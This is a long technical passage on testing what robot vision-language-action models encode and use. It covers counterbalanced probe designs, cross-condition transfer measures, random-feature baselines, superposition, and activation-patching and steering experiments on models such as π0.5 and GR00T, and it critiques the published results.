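Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether neurons encoded location differently during a trained task and during free exploration. Their mice chose where to go and spent different amounts of time in each part of the maze, so they had to balance the data after recording it. They divided the recordings by context and direction of movement, which gave four sets. For each part of the maze, they randomly removed time points until the four sets had the same number. In the training data, they then duplicated points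 until all parts of the maze were equally common. In the test data, they used each point only once.

Matching can leave very little data when the groups barely overlap. In Weber and colleagues' data, matching men and women by strength would discard much of the data at the extremes. A result from matched data therefore applies only to the range where both groups occur.

### Combinations that never occur

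None of these corrections can help if the milk was always on the left and the ketchup always on the right. Subsampling to the smallest cell keeps zero episodes, and the missing combinations have no episodes to upweight or use as matches. Regression leaves only noise. The recordings contain only the difference between u + v and −u − v, and a model that encoded only the object, or only the location, could produce exactly the same difference.

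If only one of the four cells is empty, the researcher can estimate it from the other three. Ketchup on the right should equal ketchup on the left plus milk on the right minus milk on the left. This estimate is correct if the code is additive but can be badly wrong if it is conjunctive, and the researcher can't tell which is the case from three cells alone.

An incomplete design may contain a smaller complete one. In Jiang and colleagues' LIBERO-Object set, a probe that recognises only the scene can guess the target one time in six, when chance is one in ten. The first three scenes all contain cream cheese, milk, tomato sauce and butter. Restricting the analysis to those scenes and targets gives a complete block of 12 cells, in which the same probe can do no better than chance, now one in four. These cells are a fifth of the data, and no complete block in the set is larger.

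Replaying saved states can fill some gaps by pairing an existing image with an instruction that the robot never received or never carried out. It can't supply a missing layout, so if the milk was never on the right, the researcher has to put it there and record new episodes.

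## Is a variable encoded the same way in every combination?

Suppose the researcher has put the milk and the ketchup on the left and on the right equally often, and the object probe scores 100% on new episodes. Location alone can't explain that score, but the model could still be using a conjunctive code, with unrelated patterns for milk on the left and milk on the right.

A stricter test is to train the probe on some combinations and test it on combinations left out of training. Here, the researcher would train it to tell milk from ketchup when the target is on the left, then test it when the target is on the right. If the model encodes milk the same way in both places, the probe should still work. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't check this, because every combination contributes episodes to both the training set and the test set.

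### Two measures of transfer

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call the accuracy on unseen combinations cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). It is an average over the possible choices S of training cells:

CCGP = average over S of [accuracy on the remaining cells after training on S].

Each S must contain cells for both values of the variable.

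Their other measure, the parallelism score, requires no classifier. Take the average activation in each cell and subtract ketchup from milk within each location:

u_left = x̄(milk, left) − x̄(ketchup, left)

u_right = x̄(milk, right) − x̄(ketchup, right)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two differences, (u_left · u_right)/(|u_left||u_right|). It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With more than two pairs of cells, it is the average cosine over all pairs of differences. Bernardi and colleagues didn't want to assume which cells belong together, so they tried every pairing and kept the highest average. A researcher who set the locations can pair the cells that share a location.

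In the following example, an activation has only three numbers.

| Cell | Activation |
|---|---|
| Milk, left | (1, 0, 1) |
| Ketchup, left | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Milk, right | (0, 1, −1) |
| Ketchup, right | (0, −1, −1) |

A probe trained on all four cells can use the weights (1, 1, 0) and classify them all correctly. A probe trained and tested within one location also scores 100%. But a probe trained only on the left uses the weights (1, 0, 0), which give both cells on the right a score of zero, so it can only guess there. The object differences are (2, 0, 0) on the left and (0, 2, 0) on the right, and their parallelism score is 0.

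The same activations do have a transferable code for location. A probe trained to tell left from right on the milk cells has the weights (1, −1, 2), and it classifies both ketchup cells correctly. The parallelism score for location is only 1/3, so transfer doesn't require a score near 1.

The factorial model explains when transfer works. Let a be half the difference between milk and ketchup averaged over both locations, and let d be the interaction between object and location. Half the object difference is then a + d on the left and a − d on the right. Once the researcher has subtracted each location's average, a probe trained on the left gives milk on the right the score

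(a + d)·(a − d) = |a|² − |d|².

This rule applied to the truth probes and the word "not". In the example, a is (½, ½, 0) and d is (½, −½, 0), so the two terms cancel. If d were longer than a, the probe would score below chance.

*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports that a classifier trained on brain activity for a person's own position, left or right on a screen, scored 73% on the position of the prey the person chose and 32% on that of the other prey. The paper interprets the 32% as the same code with its direction reversed. But people are likely to be near the prey they chase and may be far from the other, so a classifier that decoded only their own position could also produce both scores, unless the analysis separated the positions.

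In a two-by-two design, averaging CCGP over every choice of training cells is risky. Two of the four choices are the mirrored layouts (milk on the left and ketchup on the right, or the reverse), which confound object with location. If the code is additive and its object and location parts are equally long, these two choices each give 50% accuracy, and CCGP is 75%. If the location part is longer, they each give 0% and CCGP falls to 50%, even though the object transfers perfectly between locations. Reporting only the transfers from left to right and from right to left is safer.

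A high parallelism score doesn't guarantee transfer either. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the test cells may lie much closer together than the training cells, so that noise hides the difference between the test cells. They compare CCGP with simulations that move each cell's activations to a random position while preserving the overall spread and the shape of the noise. This comparison matters because a random arrangement of only a few cells can transfer well by chance, however many trials are run.

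### Conjunctive codes in brains and networks

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct responses switched between two sets, called contexts, without warning every 50 to 70 trials. This gave eight combinations of image and context.

Just after an image appeared, a classifier could identify the context from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, but CCGP was about 80%.

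To look for conjunctive parts of the code, they tried to decode all 35 ways of dividing the eight cells into two groups of four. Most of these groupings correspond to no variable in the task, and a linear classifier fails on many of them if the code is purely additive. Average accuracy was 70 to 75% before the image and 88 to 89% after it. Simulated additive codes with the same CCGP for the main variables had significantly lower accuracy. The neural code therefore represented some variables in a form that transfers across combinations, but it also had parts specific to particular combinations.

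They found the same mixture in a small artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and by whether they were above four. A linear classifier could decode all 35 groupings of the digits 1 to 8 from the network's last hidden layer almost perfectly, but only the two groupings it was trained on had a CCGP significantly above chance.

They also link transfer to performance, because CCGP for context fell significantly when the monkeys made mistakes, while the drop in ordinary accuracy was not significant. The evidence for this contrast is weak because ordinary accuracy still fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with 7 to 11 for CCGP, and the estimates of its drop were about three times as noisy.

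Demixed principal component analysis (demixed PCA) measures the shared and conjunctive parts directly. Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, whatever causes the variation. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that first splits the activations X into averages by factor, as in the factorial model: X = X_object + X_location + X_interaction + X_noise. For each part φ, it then finds two matrices that minimise ‖X_φ − F_φD_φX‖². D_φ reduces the full activations to a few components, and F_φ reconstructs the part from them. In the three-number example, demixed PCA would find an object component even though the object probe doesn't transfer, but the interaction would have as much variance as the object part, which is a warning sign. Noise in the cell averages inflates the interaction, so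 the researcher should check that the interaction looks the same in two separate halves of the episodes.

### Random features also pass a linear probe

A linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt drew pairs of random numbers, passed them through 256 random cosine functions and then through a two-layer network, and trained a linear probe to recover the pair from the network's output. Once an untrained network had about 100 units per layer, the probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly. Each unit computes a different nonlinear mixture of its inputs, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function. With that many units, a probe can also easily learn a separate rule for each cell.

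Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further diagnostics. Reverse predictivity swaps the direction of the prediction and asks how well the variables z predict the activations f:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²,

where W and μ give the best linear fit and E is the average over inputs. This is the share of the activations' variance that the variables explain linearly. For r independent variables, it can't exceed the share of variance in the r largest principal components, and the paper also reports it as a fraction of that ceiling.

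Spectral concentration measures how closely the variables line up with the main directions of variation. It is the average share of each of the r largest principal components that the variables explain, after the components are rescaled to equal variance. The last diagnostic, out-of-distribution generalisation, measures transfer to new conditions. In the simulation, the probe was trained on pairs near the centre of the range and tested on pairs further out.

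The table shows the results for networks with 1,024 units per layer. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

| Network | Ordinary probe (R²) | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration | Outside the training range (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.786 | Near 1 | 0.996 |
| Untrained | 1.000 | About 0.2 | 0.713 | 0.892 |

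At this size, only reverse predictivity separates the untrained network clearly from the other two. The transfer test separates them better in smaller networks.

They then tested pretrained vision models on drawings of four people and two animals, each with its own position, in two visual styles. These are the results for DINOv3-B/16 and an untrained copy.

| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
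| Ordinary probe (R²) | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.188 | 0.023 |
| Share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation after transfer to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Reverse predictivity was 0.145 to 0.235 higher in all six pretrained transformers than in their untrained copies. The effect of pretraining on transfer between styles was less consistent. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the correlation was 0.34 with pretraining and 0.31 without it.

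Low reverse predictivity does little to undermine a probing result. A VLA must represent much more than the target object, so the object may account for very little of the variance and still matter. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models encoded positions more accurately, even though positions accounted for a smaller share of their variance. Untrained networks can also score higher on this measure than trained ones. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes, reverse predictivity was 0.61 for untrained copies of DINOv3 and 0.09 for the pretrained model.

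The more worrying result for counterbalanced designs is that a probe can generalise to unseen combinations as well on an untrained model as on a pretrained one. Using 3D Shapes, a set of simple rendered scenes, Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on half of the combinations of two factors, chosen in a checkerboard pattern, and tested it on the other half. It reached an R² of 0.95 on the pretrained DINOv3 and 0.96 on an untrained copy. On dSprites, the probe did better on the pretrained model, with an R² of 0.42 compared with 0.17 on the untrained one.

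Transfer to unseen combinations doesn't show that training created the encoding. An untrained copy of the VLA also receives the word "ketchup" in its instruction, so a target-object probe could well transfer between locations there too. A researcher should run the same probe on that copy as a baseline. The trained model's score is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

### An additive code that doesn't transfer

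A probe can also fail on new combinations when the code is perfectly additive. This can happen if a network represents more concepts than its activations have numbers, which is called superposition. Take three concepts with strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1, and let the activation have two numbers:

x = z₁(1, 0) + z₂(−½, √3/2) + z₃(−½, −√3/2).

In an example with three concepts, each activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and at most two concepts are active at once. A probe has to detect whether z₁, the strength of concept 1, is above 0.5. Its training set contains concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together. The readout x₁ + x₂/√3 classifies all of these examples correctly, because it equals z₁ when concepts 1 and 2 are active and is never above zero when concepts 2 and 3 are. But when concepts 1 and 3 are active together, a combination absent from training, the readout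 equals z₁ − z₃. If both strengths are uniformly random, accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in larger simulations. It compared linear probes with sparse coding, which looks for a small set of active concepts that together reproduce the activation. In the three-concept example, sparse coding would recover z₁ exactly. In the simulations with up to 500 concepts, linear probes scored about 0.83 on the withheld combinations. Sparse coding scored 0.92 when it had to learn the concepts' directions from data and about 0.97 when it was given the true directions. With thousands of concepts, sparse coding could no longer learn the directions well and scored lower than the linear probes.

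They also tested two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, but only on ordinary held-out text. On Gemma, sparse coding scored 95.8% and linear probes scored 95.6%. They acknowledge that this doesn't test transfer, because no public set of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts, so it is still unclear how often superposition causes transfer to fail in real models. A counterbalanced robot set would be a good way to test this, since the researcher knows every combination and can withhold any of them.

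### Places attached to object words

Some of the best evidence for a shared location code comes from vision-language models. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, placed images of objects at each position of a 4-by-4 grid, on random backgrounds, and gave 11 models a question that named the object. They recorded the activation at the object's word, not at the image tokens. For each object they subtracted its average over the 16 positions, then averaged the result over all objects:

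Δ(i, j) = average over objects o of [x(o, i, j) − x̄(o)].

This calculation gives the location part b_j in the factorial model. In the middle layers, the 16 vectors form an approximate grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction.

Averaging over objects cancels the interactions, so a neat grid could appear even if much of the location code differed from object to object. Kang and colleagues found stronger evidence for a shared code by adding the averaged location vectors to object words in questions about ordinary photographs. The median model reversed its left-or-right answers in about 64% of cases, compared with about 30% for random vectors of the same length. This shows that vectors averaged over one set of objects also affected answers about other objects. To measure how much of the code is conjunctive, one would compute x(o, i, j) − x̄(o) − Δ(i, j) for each object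 and check whether it is larger than noise.

### A map that a linear probe couldn't read

A linear probe can also fail because of how the researcher sets up its task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moves through a grid with walls to reach a goal. The probe receives an activation and the column and row of one cell, and classifies that cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or outside the grid. A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly, and a linear probe 39.1%. The paper suggests that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

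The comparison doesn't support that suggestion, because the linear probe could not have drawn the map from any activation. Its score for each type of square is

w·x + p·column + q·row + c.

Within one grid, the activation x is the same for every square, so it adds a constant to each type's score. The difference between the scores for "goal" and "open floor" can only rise or fall steadily across the grid. If "open floor" scores higher than "goal" in the squares on both sides of the goal, it also scores higher in the goal's own square. This would be true even if the activation contained the goal's column and row as two plain numbers. A probe with a hidden layer can compare those numbers with the square's own column and row.

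A fairer test would train one linear probe to predict the goal's column and another to predict its row, or a separate linear probe for each square. The nonlinear result still shows that the activations contain rough information about where the agent and the goal are. Even in the largest grids, the nonlinear probe's top prediction for each was on average less than two steps from the true position.

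### What a failed transfer can mean

The simplest explanation is that the probe saw too few combinations. If it has seen milk and ketchup in only one place, nothing in its training separates the part of the code that is common to all places from the part specific to that one. With L locations and training on all but one, the score for milk in the last location is about

|a|² − |d|²/(L − 1).

This assumes that the probe's weights follow the average difference between milk and ketchup, and that the specific parts are equally long and perpendicular to the shared part. The specific part counts in full with two locations but only for an eighth with nine, so even a small shared part will transfer once there are enough locations. If each location has its own unrelated direction for milk, |d|² is exactly (L − 1)|a|², and the score stays at zero however many locations the researcher adds.

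A curved representation causes a different kind of failure. Hue is circular, so both ends of its scale are the same red, and a linear probe can't represent that. In Kutluozen and colleagues' tests on drawn faces, a probe's predictions of skin hue correlated at 0.93 with the true values on ordinary held-out images. When they trained the probe on half of the hue range and tested it on the other half, it did worse than always guessing the average. The model had encoded hue, but the probe had fit a straight line to part of a curve. A robot's gripper angle could cause the same problem.

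| Explanation | Further measurement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training combinations | Train on more locations or objects | Transfer improves |
| Curved representation | Use a nonlinear probe, or predict the sine and cosine of an angle | Transfer improves with the same training combinations |
| Conjunctive code | Train a linear probe to separate milk-left and ketchup-right from the other two cells | The probe succeeds, and the other two remedies don't restore transfer |

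The nonlinear probe is less risky here than in an ordinary test. It can still learn a separate rule for every training cell, but those rules won't help it with a cell left out of training. As with the colour of the Othello discs, the linear probe in the last row can't succeed if the code is additive. Its success alone isn't decisive, because a curve can also produce an interaction.

A change of offset or scale should be ruled out before any of these. When Kutluozen and colleagues tested a position probe trained on one drawing style on the other, R² was −58.8, although the predictions still correlated with the true positions. After they rescaled the predictions using half of the new images, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

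ETHRC's object score of 0.998 doesn't show whether GR00T N1.6 encodes the bottle the same way on the left and on the right. The training layouts covered every pair of object and location, so nine unrelated patterns, one for each pair, could have produced the same score. The club could train the object probe on the 65 episodes with the target on the left or in the middle and test it on the 29 with the target on the right, although a high score could again be due to the object's name in the prompt.

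The equivalent test for location would be more informative, because no prompt mentions a place. The club could train the location probe on the 65 episodes with the bottle or the can as the target and test it on the 29 episodes with the orange, preferably using only the first time step.

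## Does the agent act on the variables that a probe can separate?

A probe can show that a variable is decodable, even in a form that transfers between locations, but not that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and watch what the robot does. The standard method is activation patching. The researcher saves some of the model's activations while it runs on one input (the donor run), then substitutes them at the same point in the network while it runs on another input (the recipient run). If the robot's behavior in the recipient run shifts towards its behavior in the donor run, the model uses something that those activations carry.

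### Crossing the donor with the recipient

Patching can be confounded in the same way as probing. Suppose the can is on the left, the bottle in the middle and the orange on the right. The target is the can in the donor run and the orange in the recipient run. If the arm goes left after patching, the patched activations may have encoded "can" or "left".

Rearranging the recipient's scene separates the two. Suppose the recipient has the bottle on the left, the orange in the middle and the can on the right, and its instruction still asks for the orange.

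| What the patched activations carry | Where the arm goes | What lies there |
|---|---|---|
| The target object | Right | Can |
| The target location, or the movement towards it | Left | Bottle |
| Nothing that the model uses | Middle | Orange |

The six layouts and three requests give 18 possible donors. Each donor has four suitable recipients, in which the donor's target is in a new place and the instruction asks for the one object that is neither that target nor in the place the target occupied in the donor. The full crossed experiment therefore has 72 donor-recipient pairs.

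The second row is still consistent with two explanations, because the donor's activations could encode a place or the movements that take the arm there. Starting the recipient's arm from a different position would distinguish them, since the same movements would then take the arm to a different place.

### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues applied this method, which they call activation injection, to whole episodes in five VLAs. They recorded the model's activations during a successful run of task A, then started task B with its own scene and instruction and overwrote the activations at every time step with those recorded from task A. In π0.5, they replaced activations in the last two of the 18 layers of the action expert, the part of the network that generates movements. They did this at all 50 positions that hold upcoming actions and left the image and instruction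 tokens unchanged.

To score a run, they compared the direction of the robot's action a with the actions from normal runs of the two tasks:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B).

A positive Δ means that the robot moved more like task A, the donor. The main override rate leaves out ties, defined as values of Δ between −0.05 and 0.05. A second version includes ties and measures how often Δ was above zero.

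| Model | Episodes | Override rate, ties left out | Override rate, ties counted | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Ties make no difference for π0.5, but they make up 60% of the steps for X-VLA, so its 99.8% covers only the other 40%. The two GR00T figures aren't comparable, because the 6.7% comes from gripper velocity instead of the action vector. X-VLA scores 52.8% when measured by velocity with ties counted.

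SmolVLA's 52.1% has no tie band, but it is the average of two experiments. Grant and colleagues found an override rate of 78.6% when they injected activations into SmolVLA's action expert and 25.6% when they injected them into its vision-language part. The fair comparison with π0.5's 99.6% is therefore 78.6%. GR00T's 57.0% also combines widely different rates, from 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal to 33.3% on LIBERO-Long.

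### A recorded movement or a remembered place?

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 runs "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to fixed places in the workspace. To test this on a real robot, they fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, and used two of the tasks as donor and recipient. One was to put a plush toy in a bowl, and the other was to stack a grey block on a blue one.

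With the block-stacking activations injected, the robot arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs, although the instruction was about the toy. With the toy-task activations injected and an instruction to stack blocks, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the task it wasn't instructed to do.

They then moved the donor's object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position, closed its gripper there and released at the recorded position. If another block was at the old position, the arm picked it up; otherwise, the gripper closed on empty air.

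The injected activations clearly don't track the object, but the choice of layers makes this result almost unavoidable. π0.5 produces an action by refining random noise, and the last layers of the action expert determine each refinement. Once Grant and colleagues overwrite those layers at every action position, the current image and instruction can no longer influence the movement. They report that when they also copied the donor's starting noise, the model's output matched the donor's action exactly. Replaying the robot's saved motor commands would also make the arm close on empty air in 50 of 50 runs.

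In the control without injection, the model got the donor's instruction and ran normally, and the arm reached the displaced object. So this π0.5 does use the camera image to update where it reaches, and the fixed coordinates come from the injected recording. That weakens the paper's claim to have explained why VLAs fail when objects move. There is stronger behavioral evidence that VLAs reach for remembered places. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that when the target was moved, five of six VLAs went almost exclusively to where it had been in training.

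The simulations also did not separate places from movements. In simulation, π0.5 outputs changes in the gripper's position, so replaying the same changes from the same starting pose leads to the same place, whether or not the network represents that place. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they also never shifted the whole scene to test whether the coordinates were relative to the workspace or to the objects in it.

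### Are inserted activations too unnatural?

Another objection to patching in general is that task A's activations may never occur naturally in task B's scene, and a network put in an unfamiliar state may behave unpredictably. At layer 16, the injected activations were 46.9 from the average of natural ones, compared with 18.0 for other natural activations, on a distance measure that accounts for normal variation.

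Grant and colleagues therefore injected random directions of the same length into the same layers of π0.5. In 200 episodes, the robot's movement was closer to the donor's 45.5% of the time, which is about chance. The random directions lay at least as far from natural activations as the recorded ones did, so distance alone can't produce the override. But they cut success on the robot's own task from 95% to 30% on LIBERO-Goal and from 92% to zero on LIBERO-Object. A drop in success after patching is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a variable, because random directions cause it too. The researcher has to show instead that the robot does what the donor did.

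They also mixed the donor's activations with the model's current ones, in 35 episodes for each mixture.

| Share from the donor | Runs that followed the donor | Successes at the recipient's task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 34 |
| 25% | 4 | 19 |
| 50% | 34 | 3 |
| 75% | 35 | 5 |
| 100% | 35 | 4 |

The 50% row is more informative than the headline rate because half of the signal from the current scene remained and could have kept the arm on its task. However, the runs come from only seven pairs of tasks.

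A last control shuffled the donor's steps to change their timing. All 54 runs followed the donor when the steps were in their original order, and 87.0% still did when they were shuffled. If a motor program is a timed sequence of movements, shuffling should have lowered the rate more, so the override rate may mostly reflect the general direction in which the arm travels. In a stricter comparison of whole gripper paths, 87.0% of 338 injected episodes were closer to the donor's path, although the figure for the Long suite was only 45.8%.

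### The instruction is decodable, but does it matter?

Grant and colleagues found that linear probes on late layers identified the category of prompt with over 99% accuracy, yet most of the models largely ignored the prompt when the scene alone identified the task. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

The 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because the categories include an empty prompt, a negated prompt and an instruction about how to move. A probe can tell these apart by length or a single word.

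They also changed the object's name in π0.5's instruction while keeping the scene fixed, and found that the name had no significant effect on where the gripper ended up. This roughly agrees with the other evidence for LIBERO-Object, but for LIBERO-Goal it conflicts with Xie and Alanwar, who found that π0.5 followed 97% of swapped instructions. The results possibly differ because Xie and Alanwar used complete instructions from other tasks, whereas changing an object's name may not produce a task that the model has learned.

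An experiment in their appendix is better evidence that π0.5 uses the instruction. They replaced the instruction with meaningless function words, keeping the number of tokens the same, and then edited one layer of the vision-language part to restore the goal. These are the results for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal, with 150 episodes in each row.

| Input and edit | Completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
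| Filler words | 12 |
| Filler words, with activations from the true instruction | 137 |
| Filler words, plus a single direction for the task | 113 |
| Filler words, plus a random direction | 6 |
| Filler words, plus another task's direction | 2 |

Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T but not in OpenVLA-OFT. In π0.5 they worked at layers 2 and 5 but failed at layers 9 and 13, so the model evidently processes the instruction early. The rest of the network still had to turn these early edits into movements, so this result is much harder to dismiss than the replay through the last two layers.

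But the donor and recipient shared a scene, so the direction that restores "put the bowl on the stove" could encode the bowl, the bowl's location or something like a task number. The edit also supplied a missing instruction, so it didn't have to override a competing one. A crossed version would compute the direction in one layout and add it in another.

In one test, Grant and colleagues came close to checking whether the model uses exactly what a classifier reads. At the last layer of π0.5's action expert, a linear classifier could tell four tasks apart with 71.9% accuracy. They copied only the 20 most informative of the layer's 1,024 numbers from one task into another, and in most pairs the robot carried on with its own task. The edit was probably too small to have an effect, because copying the 15 numbers most closely tied to the arm's movement made just as little difference, and the movement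 certainly matters at that layer. The result therefore doesn't show that the task information is unused.

### Which words change the action?

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 one layer at a time. They took 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and changed each instruction in one of several ways, such as using a synonym, reversing "left" and "right", or naming an object absent from the scene. They measured how the model's error against the demonstrated action changed when they patched activations from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one.

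Reversing the direction in an instruction had some of the largest effects on GR00T's actions but changed the overall pattern of its activations very little. A variable can therefore account for a small part of the activations and still strongly influence the action. Naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the model's actions depend little on whether the named object is present.

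Wulff and Cangelosi's results are less secure for π0.5 than for GR00T. Most of their measurements use attribution patching, a faster approximation of patching that uses gradients to estimate how the error responds to small changes. The estimates correlated with the effects of actual patching at 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign. Wulff and Cangelosi also always compared the model with the original demonstration, so they would need to run the robot to tell whether a model that reads "right" instead of "left" moves right or just fails in some other way.

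### Blocking the route

A researcher can also stop one part of the network from receiving information from another, instead of replacing activations. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this by blocking attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. The table shows π0.5's success rates over 200 episodes per suite.

| Blocked connection | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
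|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| From text to actions | 96.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 39.0% |
| From images to actions | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between images and text | 11.5% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Between images and text, and from text to actions | 10.5% | 46.0% | 70.5% | 71.5% |

π0.5 uses the instruction on LIBERO-Goal, since success there collapses if images and text can't exchange information beforehand (fourth row). The instruction evidently reaches the action through the image tokens. Taken alone, the second row seems to show that π0.5 ignores language on three of the four suites, including LIBERO-Goal. A researcher who probed only the text tokens and then blocked them would therefore wrongly conclude that π0.5 doesn't use the instruction.

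In the Long column, blocking the exchange between images and text reduces success to zero, but also blocking the text's route to the actions brings it back to 71.5%. The second intervention removes more information, so missing information can't explain the zero. Text that hasn't exchanged information with the images must disrupt the model. This result is a reason for caution about the method, and Shi and colleagues also warn that blocking attention tests only what a model needs under that particular intervention.

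OpenVLA, by contrast, fails in every episode without access to the text, but without direct access to the images it still succeeds in 1.0 to 44.0% of episodes, depending on the suite. The images come before the instruction in its input, so the text tokens can carry information from the images.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found another difference between these two models. Linear methods accurately recovered features related to the action from π0.5, and small linear changes to its activations reliably steered the robot. π0.5 therefore encodes these features linearly and uses them. Linear methods separated such features poorly in OpenVLA, but OpenVLA may still encode them, because it also has to work out how to move the arm.

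### Decodable where nothing reads it

A variable may be easy to decode at a point in the network where it can no longer affect the output. Liao and Cao (2026, *Present but Not Remembered*) studied Octo-Small, a VLA that receives the previous camera image along with the current one. A linear probe on the tokens for the previous image explained up to 40% of the variation in its content. But neighbouring images are nearly identical, and after they subtracted what the current image could predict, at most 2% was left.

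They then replaced the previous image's activations with those from another episode and measured how far the action moved. Octo's actions are partly random, so even replacing activations with a copy of themselves moved the action by about 0.15. The table gives the effects with this baseline subtracted.

| Layer | Current image visible | Current image blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 |
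| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses the past only when the current image is almost completely lost. The middle column doesn't quite support this, because in the early layers the previous image affects the action even when the current one is visible. Blacking out the current image only increases the effect.

The zero at layer 11 has a simpler explanation. Layer 11 is the last layer, and nothing after it reads those tokens, so their contents can't affect the action, even though the probe still explained over 30% of the variation there. A researcher should therefore probe activations that a later part of the network reads. ETHRC's object and location probes meet this condition because they used vectors that GR00T's action part reads.

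The result also depends on the model. In CronusVLA, which has a different architecture, the previous images had less effect when the current one was blacked out, and inserting another episode's history steered the action towards that episode. In Octo, inserted history steered the action only slightly and couldn't compensate for a blacked-out current image. Yet in both models the history contained almost no information that wasn't also in the current image.

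### Moving left without moving up

Experiments on vision-language models have some of the cleanest controls for what information a patch carries. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) asked ten models which quadrant of a picture an object was in. Building on Kang and colleagues' location vectors, they took the difference between the average activations for two quadrants and added five times that difference to the activations at the word for the object. They then counted how much more often the answer changed to the new quadrant than when they added a random vector of the same length.

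In Janus, the model with the strongest response, this difference was 32.5 percentage points. Wang and Xu also ran two controls with changes of the same size. The difference was 3.1 points when they used the perpendicular spatial direction and −1.7 when they changed a word that named something other than the object. Both controls stayed within about 3 points of zero in the other models too, which rules out the possibility that any spatial vector, or a change to any word, would have produced the same effect. The VLA experiments could use the same controls, for example by adding a front/back vector when the alternatives are left and right.

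The location vectors can be computed from early layers, but adding them in the first few layers had almost no effect on the answer. The effect appeared only when they were added in the middle or deeper layers.

Changing a model's immediate scores for the four answers doesn't always change what it writes. When Wang and Xu pushed ten models towards wrong quadrants and let them write full answers, accuracy fell by 9 to 21 points in nine models but did not fall in Janus. Conversely, with the prompt "Let's think step by step", patching almost never changed which of the four answers scored highest at first in most models, although it could still raise the new quadrant's score. But in three of those models it reduced the accuracy of the final answer by 13 to 16 points. The equivalent test for a robot is to let the episode run and see which object the arm picks up.

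### A steering vector from two mirrored scenes

ETHRC tried to redirect GR00T N1.6 from the orange to the bottle with one fixed vector, while keeping the prompt "pick up the orange". The club added the vector to the image tokens where they pass to the action part of the model. To train the vector, they ran the robot with the orange prompt and computed the actions the model would have taken in each state with the bottle prompt. They then adjusted the vector until the steered model's actions matched those actions. They repeated this once with the steered robot, which gave 3,098 training frames in total.

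The training scenes were the club's two mirrored left/right layouts. Using both is a sensible precaution, because a vector that meant "go left" would fail in half of the cases. In 20 new runs of those two scenes, ETHRC judged by eye that the arm went for the bottle every time. The simulator recorded a successful pick in all ten runs with the bottle on the right, but the grasp failed in all ten with it on the left.

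They then put one object at the front and the other at the back. The arm didn't go for the bottle in any of four runs, two in each of two scenes. That is a tiny test, and a vector that worked half the time would fail all four runs one time in 16. The contrast with 20 out of 20 is still too large to put down to luck, but with only two new scenes it's hard to say what caused it. ETHRC calls the question of transfer open and doesn't report how often the model succeeds in those scenes with an ordinary bottle prompt.

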